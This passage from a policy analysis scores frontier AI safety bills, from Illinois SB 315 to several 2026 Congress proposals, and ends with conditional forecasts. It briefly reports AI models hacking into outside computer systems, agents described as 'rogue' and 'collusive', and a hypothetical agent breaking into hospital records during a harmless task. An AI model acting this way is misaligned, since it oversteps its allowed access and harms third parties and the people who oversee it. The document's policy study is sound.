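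Although the two companies supported the bill, the industry was divided. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress all opposed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). So did the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that another advocacy group endorsed the bill only after it had passed. That group is linked to a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

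### How the six conditions did

The table shows scores for the first and last state bills, using the same rules as for the federal bills. Question marks again indicate doubtful scores.

| | SB 1047 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete harm | No | No |
| Identifiable victim | No | No |
| Child protection | No | No |
| Industry alignment | No | Yes? |
| Undisputed terms | No? | Yes |
| Open window | No? | Yes? |
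| Near-unanimous law? | No (vetoed) | Yes |

SB 315 scores "no" for concrete harm because the catastrophes it addresses have not happened and its main duty, like that of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, is to look for danger. At the signing, Didech said the risks were not theoretical and cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a water utility that involved AI. But he said this after the votes, and the law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

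Industry alignment is doubtful because two leading developers endorsed the bill while several trade groups fought it. The window is also doubtful because nothing comparable to thalidomide had happened, although a finished text existed and legislators had heard about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had called too dangerous to release to the public.

Adding SB 315 to the federal sample changes one of the main findings, because concrete harm no longer qualifies as a necessary condition. It was present in all six near-unanimous laws and is now present in six of seven, or 0.86, which is below the 0.9 cut-off. Undisputed terms are present in all seven. All four federal bills that combined industry alignment with an open window succeeded, and SB 315 makes it five of five if both of its doubtful scores are right. If SB 315 lacked industry alignment, it is another bill that succeeded without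 that combination.

SB 315 is evidence that legislators can agree on a safety law without a past disaster, though they may need one to agree on a law that the main companies oppose. The comparison with the federal sample is imperfect, because one person has fewer chances to stop a bill quietly in Illinois than in Congress.

### Which explanation fits best

The most useful explanations are factors that changed between SB 1047 and SB 315. Federal inaction was constant, since Congress had no frontier AI law in 2024 either. It helps explain why states acted. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the Illinois law on July 6, said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, and Edly-Allen said Illinois was not willing to wait. But legislators can cite federal inaction to support a weak bill or a strong one, so it does not explain SB 315's margin.

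Public opinion has a similar weakness. Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground* describes a February 2026 poll of Illinois voters in which 85% of Democrats and independents wanted legislation on catastrophic AI risks, and about nine in ten opposed exempting AI companies from legal liability. Secure AI and another safety group, Encode AI, commissioned the poll, and the reported figures do not cover Republicans, whose votes made the result near-unanimous. The finding on liability may have helped sink SB 3444. It also suggests that voters would have accepted a tougher law than SB 315, so something other than public opinion limited the law.

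Lopsided votes are common in state legislatures, so the 110 to 0 result is not very impressive by itself. But Illinois senators do divide when an organized local group opposes a technology bill, as they did on the rent-setting bill, and SB 315 had no such opponent. Newsom, by contrast, governed a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The earlier laws probably explain how Illinois could pass its bill in 16 days. Didech told the House that his bill's provisions "closely mirror" those of New York and California, so companies and legislators had already argued over most of the wording. But neither earlier law included the audits. For those, the endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic seem more important, because a Republican who worried about burdening the industry could point to support from two of the companies that would pay for them.

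These explanations overlap. The companies could accept the template because California had removed the duties they most disliked, and the template then made compliance cheaper in each new state. This sequence fits the view that a bill's terms and industry alignment may be a single condition rather than two. The Illinois vote is therefore poor evidence of how legislators would treat a bill that restored liability or shutdown duties.

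### A real baseline, or an easy vote?

Supporters can point to several requirements that companies can no longer avoid. A developer could previously abandon a voluntary safety framework without penalty, but from 2028 Illinois can fine it for violating its own framework. The developer must also have a third party check its compliance, and must report to the state every three months, or on another agreed schedule, about catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report a danger. The law lets a company comply by following an equivalent federal standard, but only if that standard also requires independent audits.

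Transformer called the law "meaningfully stronger than anything that has come before" but not particularly burdensome. Jonathan Iwry, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that the requirements were modest given the scale of the technology, and that the question was whether they would lead to stronger rules or become the long-term norm.

The law's text supports the view that it was easy to pass because it demands little. An auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, not whether they were adequate. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, who helped shape the bill, gave the example of a company that follows every step of its framework and still releases something risky. The reporting duty is also narrow. Its category for the theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work, covers only thefts that lead to death or injury.

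The penalties are also small for the companies concerned, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, so $3 million was about half an hour's revenue.

Both readings can be true, because a modest duty may still be worth having when there was none before. But the law also gives companies a reason to weaken the promises it enforces. A developer can be fined for skipping specific tests it committed to, but it promises almost nothing by saying it "may" consult outside experts. The NYU center found vague commitments of this kind in several developers' existing frameworks. Illinois requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework, which may discourage it from weakening the framework later, but there is no similar check on a framework that is vague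 from the start.

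## What the conditions predict for frontier AI bills in Congress

When Illinois passed SB 315, two leading developers had endorsed it, and California and New York had already settled most of its wording. No bill in Congress was in that position in the autumn of 2026, even though members were hearing much more alarming news about AI than Illinois legislators had heard in May.

### From the September alarm to the voluntary accord

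In September the heads of AI companies warned about the dangers of their own technology and asked for regulation (PBS News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). Companies were also disclosing safety incidents, some involving models that had hacked into outside computer systems. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

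Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to advance. President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would end the United States' lead over China. Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

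The most promising talks were between Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Semafor described their unpublished bill as the only one with a chance before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, a narrower concern than the loss of control that had alarmed Schiff. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the talks. But senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, and the talks had stalled by September 29. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session.

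That same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

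Cruz blocked the bill by objecting. He said it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that federal standards also had to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". In Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Warner answers such doubts by saying that no member he had talked to in either party thought Congress should stand still. That may be true, but it is easier to agree that Congress should act than to agree on an AI Safety Board. Since one objection was enough to stop the bill, the episode doesn't show how many senators would have voted for it.

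Neither the procedure nor the sponsor seems to have been the problem. The Senate passed two other Warner bills, one on health care cybersecurity and one on customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). On September 30 Cruz also blocked a bill by his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Deepfakes are a far more concrete harm than an AI catastrophe, so addressing a concrete harm would not by itself have protected Warner's bill.

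A few hours after Cruz stopped Warner's bill, the White House released a one-page accord signed by Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

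The accord probably made legislation less urgent for Republican leaders. When reporters asked Johnson about a bill, he praised the industry's principles and promised further deliberation. But the accord also gave outside evaluation the president's endorsement, which could make it harder for Republicans to call a bill requiring such evaluation extreme.

### Anthropic's draft and the new bills

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's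 control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had advocated openly since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model, and that passing it might forestall stronger rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company said it would revise the draft after other safety advocates made similar complaints.

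The leak is useful evidence about industry alignment. A company can sincerely want a federal law that sets a high threshold for government action, so a general request for regulation should not count as support for any particular bill. The backlash also suggests that safety groups could have the same role that bereaved parents had in the dispute over the KIDS Act. If they call a weak bill worse than nothing, Democrats can vote against it without seeming careless about safety.

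Democrats won the House in the midterm elections on November 3. On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They released the draft text on December 2 (Targeted News Service), and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had meanwhile revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and California Republican Jay Obernolte had backed in July.

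| Bill | What it would require | Who would run it | Main sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Published frameworks, independent audits, incident reports | Commerce Department | Obernolte (R), Franklin (R), Trahan (D) |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A federal program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Energy Department | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The ability to slow or shut down the most powerful systems, and obedience to government orders to do so | Department of Homeland Security | Lieu (D), Moran (R) |
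| AI Safety Board bill | Enforceable standards, early access to models, safety plans, incident reports | A new board in the Commerce Department | Warner (D), Schatz (D) |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluations, with power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Trahan (D) |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations, and government approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Schiff (D) |
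| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Binding standards, government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on the pace of development | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) |

The original FRONTIER Act would set different duties for developers of different sizes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards as one of the bill's aims, and the bill would override state laws on AI development for three years. Overriding state laws had already been the main complaint about the sponsors' June draft. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)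 reports that a safety group thought the draft also did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

None of the three bills from early December would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The shift may be mostly among Democrats. When Trahan removed the override, she lost Obernolte as a formal partner, although she says they are still talking. The federal privacy bills lost their bipartisan support in a similar way. Trahan's bill may also have changed in other ways that Obernolte disliked.

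The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability, holding developers responsible when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. If a company's agent broke into a hospital's records while carrying out a customer's harmless request, the hospital would have a claim. Hawley plans a separate liability bill, so the idea has some Republican support.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to build them. The center could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three bills, but note that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The government's emergency power to stop a model would begin almost immediately.

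Maloy's reasons for sponsoring the SAFE AI Act suggest how to present it to other Republicans. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), she stresses clear rules, an outside check on companies' work, and Utah's freedom to set its own safeguards, but does not mention limits on the pace of development.

### Do the 2026 incidents count as concrete harm?

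Part of the harm has already happened. AI models have hacked into companies and government databases. Under the earlier scoring rules, a smaller event of the same kind counts as a yes if investigators have established its cause. The cause is fairly clear when the developer has disclosed what its model did.

Legislators disagree about whom to blame. Jacobs blames companies that "write their own rules", while Trump called the whole issue a hoax and Johnson thought talk of human extinction was overstated. A company whose agent breaks into another computer during a test can say it did not intend the break-in, which fits what Deborah Stone called an inadvertent story. That could change if documents showed executives knew of the danger. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

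The bills' main provisions don't name the harmful act either. They require frameworks, tests or permission, much as the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require companies to look for bias. The incidents therefore score one out of three for concreteness, and the bills don't meet that condition.

A different kind of bill, aimed at cyberattacks by people using AI, would meet the conditions better. Almost everyone would blame the hackers, and the bill could forbid a specific act, such as knowingly selling an AI tool built to break into computers. It would resemble the TRACED Act. But hacking is already illegal, so the bill would have to add something to existing law, and it would do little about a model that hacks a system on its own.

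The incidents also lack an identifiable victim. A hacked company can describe its losses, but its managers may not want to tell a committee how weak their security was, and the people whose records were in a database may never learn what happened to them. A named patient whose treatment failed because of an AI agent would meet this condition, as would a family that lost someone in an AI-assisted attack that the bill would have prevented.

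Some of the latest news concerns danger rather than harm. At the start of December, the National Security Agency urged an immediate upgrade of cryptography after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a discovery shows that greater harm is possible, which is one of Thomas Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. But it has no victims and is not tied to a particular place, and the remedy it suggests, better encryption, does not require any of the seven bills.

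### How the bills score

None of the seven bills meets the conditions of concrete harm, identifiable victims or child protection. The table shows the scores for the other three conditions, with question marks where a score is doubtful.

| Bill | Industry alignment | Undisputed terms | Open window |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July) | No? | No | Yes |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | No? | Yes |
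| AI Kill Switch Act | No | No? | Yes |
| AI Safety Board bill | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No | No | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | No | No | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No | No | Yes? |

The July FRONTIER Act gets a question mark for industry alignment because it offers the single national standard that companies usually want. The testing and shutdown bills get question marks for their terms because they have sponsors from both parties, and the leaders have objected to regulating AI at all rather than to those bills' clauses. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the shutdown bill as aimed only at systems that can cause catastrophic harm, which may help it avoid some of the resistance to broader rules.

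The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but under the scoring rule, the September alarm and the existence of a text are enough to score the window condition as a yes. The rule is generous here because it doesn't account for how little of the session is left. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) had already judged by mid-September that the window before the midterms was essentially shut.

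No near-unanimous law met only the window condition. SB 315 also lacked a concrete harm, but it had industry alignment and undisputed terms. A frontier AI bill without a past disaster therefore seems to need both of those conditions, which may amount to one. One state law is weak evidence for this, but the federal sample also supports it, because every bill with disputed terms failed.

### Provisions that could win 90%, and provisions that could not

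The bills' separate provisions have very different prospects. The table applies the earlier marks, "scattered", "bloc" and "gatekeeper".

| Provision | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Scattered | Three states require them, and bipartisan federal bills include them |
| Incident reports | Scattered | Three states require them, and Warner included them in a bill he called "pared down" |
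| Whistleblower protection | Scattered | California and Illinois have enacted it |
| Independent audits | Scattered? | Illinois has enacted them, and the White House accord includes outside evaluators |
| Government testing before release | Bloc? | Hawley supports it, but Johnson prefers self-regulation |
| Licensing, or broad power to block a model | Bloc | Cruz objected to giving the Commerce Department so much authority |
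| Liability for unintended harm | Bloc | Lawsuits usually divide the parties, though Hawley is an exception |
| Limits on the pace of development | Gatekeeper | Trump and Johnson reject government limits |
| Override of state laws | Bloc | Many Democrats oppose it, while Cruz insists on addressing state laws |

A federal bill with only the first three provisions would require little beyond what the largest developers already do under state law. Members who voted no would have to defend secrecy about serious incidents, or the right to punish an employee who reports one. Incident reporting probably has the best prospects, because members who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that the government should hear about a serious failure. The reports might also help settle their disagreement.

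Audits divided Illinois legislators until the sponsors specified who could perform them. Republicans in Congress may now find audits easier to accept, because a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. It would be awkward for them to call a requirement burdensome when Trump's own staff impose it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the administration's current approach to releases also resembles the approval system in the MONITOR Act. Republicans could accept that approach in practice but still oppose writing it into law, because a statute would bind later presidents and give companies something to challenge in court.

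Preemption is the hardest term to avoid. The 99 to 1 vote in 2025 may give sponsors a reason to leave it out, but doing so risks another objection from Cruz, who can block any request for unanimous consent whichever party runs the Senate. Maria Cantwell, meanwhile, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. One possible compromise is to override state laws only on frameworks and incident reports, leaving states free to legislate on all other matters, including liability and children. Companies would then file one kind of report, and states would lose little authority. It is uncertain whether Cruz would accept such a narrow override, since he wants to deal with the whole patchwork of state laws.

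### Would it take a disaster?

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who cosponsored Warner's bill, said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election. Many people expect that only a catastrophe would bring real agreement. The drug amendments of 1962 and the oil spill law of 1990 support this view, because Congress had argued over both subjects for years before a disaster helped produce unanimous votes.

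SB 315 passed without a disaster, and the Equifax breach produced only a small law despite enormous attention. A disaster makes inaction harder to defend, but it doesn't settle whether states may pass stricter rules or who may sue. After one, Republicans might blame the attackers and want tougher criminal penalties, while Democrats might blame the developer and want it held liable. A wide margin would then depend on whether investigators could quickly establish what had happened and whether there was already a bill both parties could accept.

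Others worry that laws written after disasters are bad. Cruz warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner", and a frightened Congress could easily ban the wrong thing or give an agency powers it doesn't know how to use. The 1962 drug law is the best answer in the record to this worry, because Estes Kefauver had been working on it well before the thalidomide scandal. This suggests that the December bills could matter even if none passes, since after a disaster members would use whatever text was ready.

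Relying on a disaster also means the harm has to happen first. Warner warned against this when he introduced an earlier testing bill in July. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) quotes prepared remarks in which he says the worst security failures often come when officials "recognize a threat but fail to act until after a crisis".

### Polls and majorities

Some supporters of regulation think public opinion is already strong enough. A poll by the news site Transformer found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, and the Illinois poll mentioned earlier found that large majorities support legislation on catastrophic risks. Politicians in both parties have noticed this support. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the shutdown bill, argued in a Transformer essay that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards, and Trahan argued there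 that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to act.

Polls like these are better evidence that legislators can safely support a bill than that it will get a vote. Respondents don't have to choose between the SAFE AI Act and a weaker bill, or say whether the bill would change how they vote. Question wording can also affect the results a good deal. Voters supported action on robocalls and children's online safety for years while bills on both stalled. If public opinion starts to decide the issue, the first sign will probably be a candidate losing a primary over AI, which would frighten legislators more than another poll.

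The better objection to aiming for 90% support is that a bill can become law without it. Even overriding a veto takes only two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Advocates of licensing or liability might therefore do better to seek the 60 senators needed to end debate than to remove provisions until nobody objects.

This is right about what the Constitution and Senate rules require, but a contested bill also needs a leader willing to give it floor time. From January, a Democratic House could pass a strong bill under a special rule with few Republican votes. In the Senate, the bill would need Republican votes or a change to the filibuster. It would then need either Trump's consent or many Republicans willing to override his veto. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that executives were already preparing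 for a Democratic Congress before the election. They may therefore offer concessions in 2027 that they would not have considered in September.

A near-unanimous law could also make a stronger one less likely. If Congress passed a bill on frameworks and incident reports, members could say they had dealt with AI, which is one of the reasons John Kingdon gives for a policy window closing. Hashim raised this fear about Anthropic's draft. But incident reports might also reveal problems that justify further rules, making a stronger law more likely. Much depends on whether the first law overrides state laws, since states could still pass stricter rules if it only set a minimum standard.

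### Conditional forecasts

All of these bills will lapse in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Each starts with poor odds, since about 2.5% of AI bills since 2015 have become law. The percentages below are judgments informed by the cases, not results of the scoring method. "Frontier safety law" means a federal law that puts binding safety duties on frontier developers.

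| If this happens | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The current Congress ends on schedule | 98% that it enacts no frontier safety law | Trump signs one by early January 2027, alone or inside another bill |
| In 2027–28, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorse a bill limited to frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and audits, with at most a narrow override of state laws, and both chambers hold a final vote | 75% that it passes near-unanimously | More than 10% of either chamber votes no |
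| A bill in 2027–28 keeps licensing, broad liability or limits on pace, and no AI catastrophe occurs | 3% that it becomes law near-unanimously, and perhaps 10% that it becomes law at all | It becomes law, particularly with 90% support |
| Before mid-2027, an AI system causes a catastrophe in the United States and investigators establish how within three months | 60% that Congress enacts a frontier safety law within 18 months of the event | Congress holds hearings but passes nothing, as with Cambridge Analytica |
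| Trump endorses a specific frontier safety bill in 2027 | 50% that both chambers vote on it within a year | Leaders in either chamber still refuse to schedule it |

The second forecast assumes that the bill gets a final vote in both chambers, which is the most difficult step. Without that assumption, the chance that such a bill becomes law with near-unanimous support by January 2029 is perhaps one in six. Cruz might object, safety groups might call it too weak, or Democratic leaders might decide to hold out for more after the 2028 election.

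Several events in early 2027 should change these numbers. If Obernolte returned to the FRONTIER Act, that would suggest the parties had compromised on state laws. A published bill from Cruz and Klobuchar would also raise the odds, especially if Cantwell supported it. If several more Republicans joined the SAFE AI Act with its limits on pace intact, the "gatekeeper" mark beside that provision would look wrong, and the third forecast would be too low.
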